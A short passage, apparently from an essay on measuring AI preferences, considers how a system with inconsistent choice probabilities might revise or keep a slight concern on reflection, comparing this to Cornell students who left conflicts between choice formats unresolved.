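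No method predicts what happens if the system has a reason for its concern. It might decide on reflection that it owes humans their land, and that it was wrong to let the cost of two steps outweigh this. It would then rank the full plan first and the bare plan last, giving up the 90% preference and keeping both of the 52% ones. The Cornell students who left a conflict between formats alone most often explained that the situations were different enough to justify different choices. A system could say the same about humans, and keep the concern without making it consistent with anything else. Or it might conclude that the slight preference was left over from its training and drop it. The choice probabilities before reflection would be the same in every case.
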